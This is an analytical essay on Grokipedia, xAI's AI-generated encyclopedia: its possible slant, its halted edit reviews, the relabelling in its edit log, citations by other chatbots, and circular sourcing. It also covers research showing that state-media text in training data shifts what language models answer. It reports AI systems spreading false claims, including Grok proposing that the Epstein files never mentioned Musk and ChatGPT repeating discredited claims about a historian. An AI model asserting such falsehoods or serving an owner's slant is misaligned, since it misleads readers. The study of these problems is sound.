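Grokipedia's entry on OpenAI is a useful test because Musk might want it to be harsh. He co-founded OpenAI, fell out with it and now competes with it. Business Insider's *Grokipedia vs. Wikipedia* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias on five contentious subjects and found that they differed widely on Gamergate, a 2014 online harassment campaign in the video game world, but were more alike on OpenAI. This similarity is slight evidence against the idea that Grokipedia serves Musk's business interests, though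 it comes from a single entry.

Journalists chose all these pages because they expected them to be revealing. That's a sensible way to find out whether a problem exists, but it can't show how common the problem is. If a reporter reads 40 entries and writes about the five worst, the other 35 may have been fair, and nobody knows how the 40 compare with the other six million. A simple random sample of the whole site would probably include too few relevant entries to help. If 600 entries touched on Musk's interests, a sample of 1,000 would include, on average, 0.1 of them. Researchers would have to list those entries first and then sample from the list. The large comparisons instead covered politicians, controversies or heavily edited articles, so there is no good estimate of how Grokipedia treats Musk's businesses.

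Koch and Posztos found no detectable extra slant towards candidates whom Musk's political action committee supported. However, the margin of error allows for an extra shift up to half as large as the one other Republicans receive.

Grokipedia cites Musk himself more often than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 186 citations to his X account, compared with 49 in the matching Wikipedia articles. But Grokipedia has about 40,000 more citations to X altogether, so the difference may only reflect a model that draws heavily on its owner's social network.

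### What could produce a slant that matches the owner's views

A flattering entry about Musk is weaker evidence that Grokipedia reflects his views than it looks, because Grok also writes flattering entries about other people. A writer for Prospect, whom Musk presumably had no interest in promoting, looked himself up and found an "extremely flattering" article of nearly 5,000 words, almost five times as long as his Wikipedia article.

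Bayes' rule gives the general point. The odds that someone ordered the slant, after seeing an entry, are

new odds = old odds × (chance of such an entry if ordered ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose, using invented figures, that Grok would write flattering entries on 95% of business leaders if told to and 80% if not. A flattering entry would then multiply the odds that Grok was told to flatter the subject by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An omission could be much stronger evidence. If Grok would leave a widely reported scandal out of 50% of such biographies when told to protect the subject and 5% otherwise, one omission would multiply the odds of that instruction by ten. Real figures would have to come from entries on comparable people, and nobody has published them for Musk's peers.

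There are at least five possible sources of a slant that happens to match Musk's views:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model that writes the entries | The prompt itself, or a slant that disappears when the same model writes without it |
| The model's training | The same slant when Grok writes with no special instructions and no search |
| The choice of sources | A slant that changes when researchers give the same model different pages |
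| Error | Mistakes that hurt Musk's interests as often as they help them |
| Users' suggestions | Slanted passages that appear in the record of accepted edits |

xAI evidently gave Grok some rules for writing Grokipedia, though the two described here are not political. 404 Media's *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good* describes the site as what you would get by telling a language model to write "an anti-woke encyclopedia", and found the words "can't cite Wiki" left in a published entry. Although most of the original entries were adapted from Wikipedia, only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations goes to a Wikimedia site, which is consistent with a rule against citing Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that Grokipedia adds about 21 citations per 1,000 words whatever the subject, which looks like a quota, though they could not confirm one.

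An owner could slant an AI-generated encyclopedia by instructing the model to write from a political viewpoint. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that researchers generated from a language model's own knowledge. When they told the model to write about Dutch colonialism from a left-leaning viewpoint, the text scored much higher for criticism of colonialism than when they asked for a conservative or neutral one. The equivalent instructions for Grokipedia, if there are any, remain private.

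Koch and Posztos note that other companies' models might exaggerate politicians' positions in the same way. Nobody has yet asked several models to write the same biographies from the same sources, though the experiment would be inexpensive. If they all exaggerated, the exaggeration would not be evidence of Musk's influence, but the tilt to the right could still be peculiar to Grok. Grok's judgement that Grokipedia is less neutral than Wikipedia is ambiguous evidence, because a model can recognise a slant in text and still produce it when writing. Vlahos and colleagues leave open whether the slant comes from Grok's training or from xAI's prompts.

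A study of the Grok chatbot comes closer to isolating one cause, the sources Grok uses. The research company Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok whom to vote for in nearly 500 American elections, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). It recommended the Republican in 92% of them and drew partly on conservative sources. When the researchers cut off its access to the web, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The recommendations therefore depended heavily on what Grok found when it searched, though the refusals don't show that it is neutral without search. Grok's owner could still be responsible, because somebody decides how the search works, and the researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some of the requests.

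Grokipedia probably relies on searches too. *LLMpedia* describes one entry that still showed Grok's exchanges with its search tools, and others that merged people with similar names, including a politician and a basketball player. A search for a name could easily return pages about both.

In an encyclopedia as large as Grokipedia, some errors will favour Musk by chance, and his critics are more likely to notice those. *LLMpedia* rated 79.1% of the statements it checked in Grokipedia as true and 1.8% as false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% in its own generated encyclopedia. It could not classify the rest. Tuquero found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017.

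Hadad and colleagues found that an unusually large share of Grokipedia's early contributors suggested changes to entries on Musk and his companies. Admirers may have made some of those pages friendlier, but they can't be responsible for what the pages contained on the first day. Users can also influence an entry without meaning to. One user asked Grok on X to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok did so, and Grokipedia's entry on him then cited that conversation as a source. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 such links to conversations with Grok.

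Without xAI's cooperation, the most informative test would probably be to match entries on Musk's companies with entries on similar companies he doesn't own, such as Tesla with other carmakers, and have readers judge, with the names removed, whether each entry is more favourable than Wikipedia's. If 60% of the Musk entries and 40% of the others were more favourable, researchers would need about 95 entries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. General flattery, bad searches and random mistakes should affect both groups, so a gap would suggest a cause specific to Musk. That cause might be an order from him, but it could also be admiring users or a model that had learned who owns it, as Grok had when it searched for Musk's opinions. Researchers would need to see the model's instructions to rule out those other causes.

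## Can readers see and correct what the AI encyclopedia says?

Readers can propose corrections to Grokipedia, and in the site's first six months Grok often accepted or rejected them within minutes. From about 24 April 2026, Grok made no decisions for about five months, and xAI didn't announce that it had stopped. Each entry has a public log of proposed changes and Grok's decisions, but since a rewrite in March the log has shown some accepted edits as rejected.

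### From a reader's form to a changed entry

According to The Verge's *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a registered reader proposes a correction by highlighting a passage, clicking "Suggest Edit" and summarising the change in a form. The reader can also add new wording and supporting sources. The suggestion is first marked "in review", and Grok then approves or rejects it. If Grok approves the suggestion, it makes the change itself and the status becomes "implemented".

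PolitiFact found in November 2025 that readers could not view past edits and that it was unclear whether a person or Grok corrected errors. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, written the month after the site launched, described a suggestion box for sending notes to a chatbot, with no human editors or talk pages. The site later displayed a running total of approved edits and a live feed of changes.

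Grokipedia's correction form can work. In early 2026 the journalist Charlie Savage found that his entry described his career accurately but also included conservative criticism of him that cited nonexistent articles and described events that never happened. Savage (2026) reports in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that Grok removed most of the fabrications after a pseudonymous reader proposed an experiment. Many people get a worse result from a newspaper's corrections desk, but Savage needed outside help and some false claims remained. One commenter called it dystopian to have to "figure out how to persuade it to stop lying about you".

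### Who proposes the changes

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected edits from the live feed between October 2025 and January 2026. The median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. By then Grok was also writing the entries and deciding whether to accept each suggestion.

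Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own proposals and 70% of people's. These similar rates don't suggest that Grok favours its own proposals, though the two sets may have differed in quality. In one case it proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the addition for a reason a human editor might well have given, that it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement".

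Grok's review of its own proposals is still a poor safeguard against factual errors, because a model that is wrong when it makes a proposal may still be wrong when it reviews it three minutes later. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times. The article doesn't report how Grok ruled on the proposal, but nobody outside the company had a vote on it.

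The changes Grok proposed seemed to come from trending topics and the day's news on X. Whoever sets the ranking on X might therefore influence Grok's proposals without editing the encyclopedia directly.

### Five months without a decision

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, noticed in mid-2026 that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. She first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so she submitted an uncontroversial update saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Other readers had already requested it, some the day after the sale on 12 June. All the requests stayed "in review".

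DiResta and Ronald Robertson of Stanford University then looked for a pattern across the site. Grokipedia doesn't publish a ranking of its most-read entries, so they used its search box, which suggests the most-viewed titles containing the word a user types. Entering the 10,000 most common title words gave them more than 300,000 entries. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions in total. They found no approvals or rejections from the previous three months, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting.

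Grok approved 12 suggestions for the ChatGPT entry on 24 April, the day readers sent them, but none of the later ones. Approvals stopped in the same way on the largest political entries, for both parties, and on the entry for a second-division football club. A decision to avoid certain topics therefore seems an unlikely explanation.

A flood of spam is also an unlikely cause. DiResta and Robertson point out that 97% of the suggestions were labeled as factual updates, and that Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of these before the halt. But the label describes only the type of change, not its accuracy. Better evidence is that Grok's automated accounts, which made 57.8% of all the suggestions in the sample, stopped submitting them in stages between March and mid-April, before the reviews stopped.

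The backlog probably also began before the halt. Readers sent an average of 216 suggestions a week after April, or about 3,200 by 5 August, when the study came out. If that average covers the same entries as the total of 13,002, roughly three-quarters of the waiting suggestions arrived before the halt.

None of this proves that the articles themselves had stopped changing. *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026) explains that an outsider looking only at the log can't tell whether the log broke or editing stopped. DiResta and Robertson therefore turned to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It had copies of about 480 entries from both before and after 24 April, and the body text was the same in every pair.

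If a fraction *p* of all entries had changed, and the archived ones were a random sample, the chance of finding no change in 480 would be

(1 − *p*)⁴⁸⁰

If 1% of entries had changed (*p* = 1%), the check would have had only about a 0.8% chance of finding no changes, so the site was clearly not updating in the ordinary way. If someone had altered 0.1% of entries, or about 6,000, the chance of missing them all would have been about 62%. There is no sign that anyone did so, but an owner with narrow interests would need to alter far fewer than 6,000 entries.

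### How accepted edits came to look rejected

Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the exact words the reader highlighted. On 14 March 2026 Grok appears to have rewritten entries across the site, and many of those words disappeared. The logging software could no longer find them, so it changed old, accepted suggestions to "rejected" with the message "Highlighted section not found."

DiResta and Robertson discovered this because the Tow Center had kept its own copy of the earlier decisions. In that copy, Grok had approved ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales in the week of the launch. The live log now lists nine of them as rejected, though the article seems to include the requested changes. Anyone using the live log would calculate an approval rate of 10% for that week instead of 100%.

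A careful researcher could exclude every rejection with that error message. This would correct the approval rate but would not show which edits survived the rewrite, since some may have been deleted with the old text. The relabelling is a bigger problem for anyone tracing the source of a slanted passage. If a reader suggested the passage and Grok accepted it, the log should include that acceptance. When the acceptance is relabelled as a rejection, the passage looks like Grok's own work, and xAI loses evidence that might have cleared the company.

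Nothing suggests that xAI meant to falsify the record, and a software fault is enough to explain what happened. However, the live feed that would have let others keep a parallel record also stopped working between 12 January and 5 March, by which time it returned an error page.

### What restarted in September

By 30 September 2026, Grok had begun rechecking some entries and processing readers' suggestions again, according to *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site CHIP Online. DiResta and Robertson's counts end in August, so they can't show how many of the 13,002 waiting suggestions have since been decided, or whether Grok has restored the relabelled ones.

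Bill Adair, the PolitiFact founder whose two Grokipedia entries contained many mistakes, looked at the site about a month after the restart. He called it "still a hot mess" and found its articles often out of date. He also said that the new home page "always seems to feature its article about Musk". Daily copies of the page could confirm or refute this one visitor's impression.

### Thirty-two errors in one biography

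Adair found 32 errors in the Grokipedia entry about himself, which gives an idea of what a reader would face in correcting one. Only seven were pure inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact began by checking a Tampa mayor's race. The entry also explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. It was nonetheless labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

If he submitted a form for each error and Grok approved them at the 76.5% rate that DiResta and Robertson found for factual updates, about 24 corrections would go through and seven or eight errors would remain. He would then have to resubmit those to the same reviewer, perhaps with better sources. The actual approval rate for well-documented corrections could be higher, and Savage's experience suggests that persistence helps.

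The other entry, which merges him with the baseball player of the same name, would be harder to correct. Many of its sentences are true of one man or the other, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might find a good source for each. The error is in combining them, which is hard to report on a form that begins with highlighting a passage.

Adair still thinks Wikipedia can learn from Grokipedia. His Wikipedia article lacks criticism, dwells on trivial events in his career and omits more important ones, whereas Grok found details on obscure websites that Wikipedia's volunteers had missed. DiResta was similarly mixed about her own Grokipedia entry, describing it to Klonick as "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane". The good part was more in-depth than anything she would expect Wikipedia to publish about her, but the entry also included a false claim about 22 million tweets, which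 she tried to have removed.

### Influence without intent

The halt doesn't look like an attempt to protect Musk, since it kept the biggest news of the year out of the entry on his company and stalled corrections to entries on politicians of both parties. But it left readers about six weeks after the March rewrite to object to the new text, and any errors or slant still there at that point stayed until the autumn.

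An online encyclopedia can keep its readers' trust after its owner loses interest, because it stays online and looks much as it did before, whereas a neglected newspaper soon stops appearing. Musk had stopped posting about Grokipedia in February. Only xAI could restart the reviews, whether they had stopped because of neglect, a technical fault or a planned rebuild. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had objected to this concentration of control from the beginning. In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (2025), he argued that the project was less a successor to Wikipedia than a return to an older model. Printed encyclopedias under that model also went years without corrections, but their readers could at least look up the year of the edition.

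DiResta considered the silence a bigger problem than the halt itself, because other AI systems kept treating the site as a current source. One sentence on the home page would have been enough to warn people. Instead, contributors kept filling in forms. Thirteen people had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, 42.6% of all those from humans, and the most active had sent more than 8,000. One frequent contributor reported in June that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end. Besides the forms, the only option for a person with a false biography was legal action.

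xAI's side of the story is missing. DiResta didn't ask the company for comment, because it had answered her last three emails with poop emojis. The Verge did ask and received no reply, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. The nearest thing to an explanation was a post by Grok on X, which confirmed that edits had stopped and said something about reworking the model. Klonick and colleagues suspected that Grok was drawing on coverage of the study, in which case the company's chatbot was only repeating what outsiders had found. So long as the owner says nothing, a reader who suspects a buried correction and a reader who suspects a broken server have the same evidence.

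### Wikipedia's open record and its limits

Wikipedia's page history ordinarily keeps every earlier version of an article, so rewriting the article doesn't alter the record of earlier edits. Volunteers watch the list of recent changes and reverse the bad ones. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Wikimedia Foundation could presumably switch editing off, but everyone would notice if it stayed off for five months.

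A public edit history doesn't correct errors by itself. Croatian Wikipedia's page histories were public while nationalist administrators controlled the project. Omissions are also harder to spot than bad edits, and the history of Adair's article doesn't show criticism that nobody added. When Grokipedia was working, it gave the subjects of biographies a decision in minutes, whereas on Wikipedia they depend on volunteers whom Adair describes as overworked.

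Those volunteers may also become harder to find. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, considers Grokipedia a poor substitute for Wikipedia, partly because it lacks many of Wikipedia's interactive functions. But he warns that AI tools are taking Wikipedia's content and audience. Adair would like Wikipedia's editors to use AI to search for material they have missed. DiResta and Robertson also see promise in an AI-assisted encyclopedia, especially if people take part in the decisions, though Wikipedia currently blocks AI submissions.

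## How often do other AI systems cite Grokipedia?

Grok reviewed no edits to Grokipedia in the spring and summer of 2026, but other companies' chatbots could still find and cite its entries. In the largest published count, from early 2026, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in about 1.9% of its answers, while Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each cited it in less than 0.1%. Another firm's figure for ChatGPT is about a hundred times smaller. All these figures come from marketing companies, and most predate a steep fall in Grokipedia's Google rankings.

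### How a chatbot chooses its sources

To retrieve pages, a chatbot turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list. Software passes text from some of those pages to the model, which writes an answer and attaches links. A page can drop out at any of these steps. It may rank too low, or its publisher may charge for access or block the chatbot company's software. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, add that business deals affect what a chatbot can use. Reddit, for example, reportedly licensed its data to OpenAI and Google for $60 million to $70 million each.

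A site with millions of entries has an advantage on obscure subjects, where it has few competitors. Suppose the software passes ten pages to the model. If only 12 pages on the web discuss a minor Iranian foundation, even a mediocre entry will probably be among the ten, but an entry on a famous riot that 5,000 pages discuss has to rank in the top 0.2%. Grok's page on an obscure subject may also contain facts that are hard to find elsewhere, as Adair noticed in his own entry.

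The early counts fit this explanation. According to The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* (2026), the marketing software company Ahrefs found about 95,000 Grokipedia pages cited in about 263,000 ChatGPT answers. That is fewer than three answers per page, so the citations were spread thinly over many subjects. Jim Yu, head of the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) used Grokipedia mostly for "non-sensitive queries" such as definitions.

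This limits what an owner can achieve through citations. Musk might want to influence readers on immigration and Tesla, but plenty of other pages cover those subjects. He would have a better chance with a little-known critic or a small organisation, because Grokipedia may be one of the few detailed sources about them.

### The Guardian's questions

In January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then ChatGPT's newest model, just over a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that several of the citations concerned Iran, including its political institutions, the Basij paramilitary force and the ownership of large foundations. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the HIV/AIDS epidemic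 or media bias against Donald Trump. Far more pages cover these well-known controversies, which may explain the difference, though OpenAI might also have treated them with more care.

Two of the answers are more worrying than the rest. One contained stronger allegations about the Iranian government's links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell than Wikipedia does. The other repeated discredited claims about Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving in a libel trial. Evans had publicly complained about false statements in his Grokipedia entry more than two months earlier.

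OpenAI replied that the model searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and applies safety filters against links associated with "high-severity harms", according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. In that reply, OpenAI defends citing Grokipedia as one source among many but doesn't address accuracy. A false statement about a historian's work, for example, is unlikely to count as a high-severity harm.

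The Guardian's test shows that ChatGPT could pass on a false claim from Grokipedia. It can't show how often this happens, because the journalists chose the questions. If the nine citations came from nine different answers out of 13, the rate would be 69%, which is not typical of ChatGPT. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia material had also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

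### From 1.9% to 0.01%

Ahrefs keeps a large collection of questions and the answers that chatbots gave to them. The Verge published its counts for several systems at the end of January 2026:

| System | Answers citing Grokipedia | Questions asked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 263,000 | 13.6 million | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 8,600 | 9.5 million | 0.09% |
| Copilot | 7,700 | 14 million | 0.06% |

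English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million of the same ChatGPT answers, or 21%, so ChatGPT cited it about 11 times as often as Grokipedia, which was three months old. Yu said that AI Overviews usually listed Grokipedia as a supplement beside several other sources, whereas ChatGPT often cited it among the first sources.

Profound, another company that tracks AI answers, put Grokipedia at only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. Part of the gap arises because Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted links. If each answer that cites Grokipedia does so once, then

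share of citations = share of answers ÷ average number of citations per answer

At an average of five citations per answer, Ahrefs' 1.9% of answers equals about 0.39% of citations, which is still at least 19 times Profound's figure. The average ChatGPT answer would need about a hundred citations for this conversion to close the gap, which is unrealistic.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions in each sample. A sample with many requests for obscure facts will produce more Grokipedia citations than one with many requests for recipes or help with an email. The dates also matter, because Grokipedia's use was changing quickly that winter. Neither company's sample necessarily resembles what people ask ChatGPT, so multiplying either rate by the number of ChatGPT users would give a meaningless total. These companies also sell tools or advice to clients who want chatbots to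 mention them, so they have a commercial reason to present AI citations as important. The counts may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them without the questions.

Even an accurate citation rate can go out of date within a week. Klonick and DiResta cite figures from the analytics company Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations averaged 3.83% in late July and early August 2026, but 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. The decline began on the day ChatGPT changed how it generates search queries, but nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure what caused it. Reddit's earlier share was roughly 200 to 400 times Profound's figure for Grokipedia.

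### Grokipedia beside Wikipedia

By March 2026 Ahrefs had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of 70 to 1. Law (2026) reports in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* that most of Grokipedia's citations came from ChatGPT and from AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, while most of Wikipedia's came from AI Mode and AI Overviews. Grokipedia rarely appears in AI Overviews, which helps explain why Wikipedia's lead was much larger here than in the ChatGPT count. The March total can't be compared directly with January's 263,000 to measure growth, because the two counts cover different systems and may use different sets of questions.

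Wikipedia's lead was far greater in visits from search engines. Ahrefs estimated that search engines brought Wikipedia 2.1 billion page views a month and Grokipedia 1.3 million, a ratio of 1,615 to 1. Law concludes that Grokipedia has a fairly strong influence on AI citations for its size but a weak one on people, and describes it as "AI-generated content designed for AI consumption". But people who read chatbot answers that draw on Grokipedia are also part of its audience, even if they never see the entries themselves.

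Wikipedia received roughly 56 times as many citations per entry as Grokipedia, about 3.6 compared with 0.06, when citations are divided by the full number of entries in each encyclopedia. Law understates the gap, giving 6.69 citations per Wikipedia page and 0.48 per Grokipedia page, or about 14 to 1. He divided by only the pages that Ahrefs' software had visited, which numbered 738,000 on Grokipedia when the site had more than 5.6 million entries. Most Grokipedia entries had probably never appeared in an answer that Ahrefs collected.

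### Google's part in the rise and fall

Google and Bing began listing Grokipedia's pages soon after its launch. This surprised some search specialists because Google had been penalising much smaller sites for mass-producing text with AI, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google & Bing Are Indexing Grokipedia*. Google's stated policy is to judge pages by their quality, whether or not AI wrote them. *Google vs. AI Content*, by SISTRIX, a company that measures how prominently websites appear in Google, treated Grokipedia as a test of that policy when the site's visibility in Google was rising steeply.

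Grokipedia's rise in Google's search results ended in January 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) describes a rapid fall in early February, when one search for "Grokipedia" listed Wikipedia above Grokipedia's own site. A follow-up, *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026), reports further declines in the spring, around the time Google broadly revised its ranking system, and in August. The search consultant Glenn Gabe calls this pattern, in which a site full of AI-written pages climbs quickly in Google's results and then collapses, "Mt. AI."

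Estimates of Grokipedia's search traffic show a fall but differ on the peak. The marketing agency Stan Ventures, using Ahrefs data, reports more than 1.16 million monthly visits from search in February and under 210,000 in April. Law put the figure at 1.3 million in early March and said it was already half the earlier peak, which implies a peak of about 2.6 million. Another agency, SEO Engico, reported 3.2 million monthly clicks from Google in January. Similarweb's estimate of 6.7 million visits in June is not directly comparable with these figures because it also includes people who came from X or typed in the address.

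Citations fell at the same time. Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, a company that monitors AI answers, found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all began citing Grokipedia less in late January and early February. The link is unsurprising for AI Mode and AI Overviews, which are Google products that depend on its search results. ChatGPT belongs to a competitor, but Peec AI says there is evidence that ChatGPT also uses Google's search results extensively. If so, Google's ranking of Grokipedia also affects what ChatGPT can find.

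Grokipedia's average position in Google was about 41st, while Wikipedia's was 12th. In September 2025 Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 results at once, which limited many of them to the top 10 or 20. A tool with that limit would miss a page in 41st place, but it would still find Grokipedia on the obscure subjects where it ranks higher.

Bad publicity could also explain the fall in citations. The Guardian's story appeared on 24 January and The Verge's a week later, so OpenAI and Google may each have acted against an embarrassing source. Grokipedia's rankings declined at the same time, so the timing can't separate the two effects. Sites without such publicity provide more useful evidence. *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?* (Ray, 2026) examined 11 sites that lost visibility in Google in January and concluded that this could reduce their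 AI citations too. GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow* describes a similar case, a site whose AI-written local news Google had removed from its index. The fall in rankings is therefore the more likely explanation, though both authors work in search marketing and neither could see how ChatGPT chooses pages.

If it is right, Musk's reach through other companies' chatbots depends heavily on how Google ranks Grokipedia's entries, which he does not control even though he can have an entry rewritten in hours.

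Nobody appears to have published a new citation count since Grokipedia resumed editing in September 2026. In mid-October, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Everything-PR's guide for companies concerned about their image, still used Ahrefs' totals from March. A new count would be hard to interpret because Grokipedia's edits restarted at almost the same time as a Google spam update, which began on 24 September. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Weekend Impact* (Schwartz, 2026) reports large movements in search rankings over the following weekend. A change in Grokipedia's citations could therefore be due to fresher entries or to Google's update.

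### What a citation leaves open

A link to Grokipedia does not prove that an answer relied on it. The model may have learned the fact in training, or found it on other pages and listed Grokipedia as well. The Iranian telecoms answer is better evidence of reliance because its allegations went further than Wikipedia's. To measure reliance, researchers could ask a chatbot the same question with and without Grokipedia among the search results and compare the answers.

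Most cited statements are also probably correct, since many entries came from Wikipedia and many chatbot users only want a date or a definition. To learn how often citations spread the owner's views, someone would have to sort the 95,000 cited pages by subject and then check the answers for those views.

Outdated entries are a risk even when nobody intended a slant. Klonick and DiResta noted that in August 2026 Grokipedia still described the actor Vincent Pastore as alive. A chatbot that retrieved his entry could give a wrong answer with a link that made it look well supported. According to Trinity College Dublin, Yasseri warned in The Verge that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

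Counting citations can also understate Grokipedia's influence, because a model trained on its text may repeat a claim without giving any link.

### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing occurs when a claim passes through several publications and returns to its origin looking as though others have confirmed it. Suppose a Wikipedia article contains a mistake. Grok copies it into Grokipedia, and a chatbot repeats it with a link to Grokipedia. A blogger uses the chatbot's answer. A Wikipedia editor then cites the blog post as a source for the original mistake, which now appears in four places without anyone having checked it.

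Copies mislead readers because agreement between sources is normally good evidence. Suppose an encyclopedia is ten times as likely to include a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds and finds the claim in one encyclopedia should put the odds that it is true at 10 to 1. Finding it in a second, independent encyclopedia should raise the odds to 100 to 1, but finding it in one that copied the first should leave them at 10 to 1. An answer that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may therefore seem much better supported than it is.

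Readers can't easily tell which Grokipedia entries are copied from Wikipedia. Grokipedia almost never cites Wikimedia sites, and *What did Elon change?* found that even entries without the adaptation notice can be close to Wikipedia's. People who read the notice on an entry will know its text came from Wikipedia, but chatbot users see only a link to Grokipedia.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared versions of Grokipedia's articles collected ten months apart and found that it had also begun to cite itself. News reports fell by 3.6 percentage points as a share of all citations, while encyclopedias and similar reference works rose by 2.5 points. Reference works mostly summarise what others have found, so a citation is now more likely to lead to another summary than it was before, and not to the original evidence. In a similar case of circular sourcing, the entry on Guy Verhofstadt cited Grok's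 own reply to a user.

A longer loop could run through the open web. According to Peec AI, Grok also uses Google Search, so it could find a blog post based on a ChatGPT answer that had cited a Grokipedia entry, then add the post to that entry as new support. Nobody has documented a complete case, which would be hard to do because bloggers seldom say which chatbot they used and chatbot answers usually leave no public record. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia, partly because of circular sourcing, so articles should generally not cite it. But an editor can still cite a news story or blog post without knowing that the claim came from Grokipedia.

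## Can a publisher shape AI models it does not own?

A model that learned a claim from Grokipedia in training can keep repeating it after someone corrects the entry. A publisher could therefore shape a model it doesn't control through the text the model learns from. This is known as institutional influence. The best evidence that it happens concerns governments, which have published large amounts of free, uniform text for decades.

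### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. The researchers collected two sets of Chinese state writing: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long runs of the same words in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

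The share of documents that matched varied widely by subject. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions matched, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was near the average. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest came from other sites that had copied or quoted the text, so a developer who removed the government's own pages would have missed most of it.

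AI companies keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. The researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, though perhaps in articles that quoted the government.

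In the third study, an experiment, researchers trained copies of Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and retrain, on extra Chinese text. One copy received news scripted by the government, another received unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. When asked 144 questions about China, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages said it was, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

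This is the only one of the six studies that shows training text causing a change in answers. But Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have changed its answers much more than they would change a commercial model's.

The fourth study asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. With a language model as the judge, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users, including 822 put to ChatGPT.

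These two studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they do not show that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may, on average, write more favorably about China even without a script. State media is probably part of the explanation, though, because scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese text in the third study.

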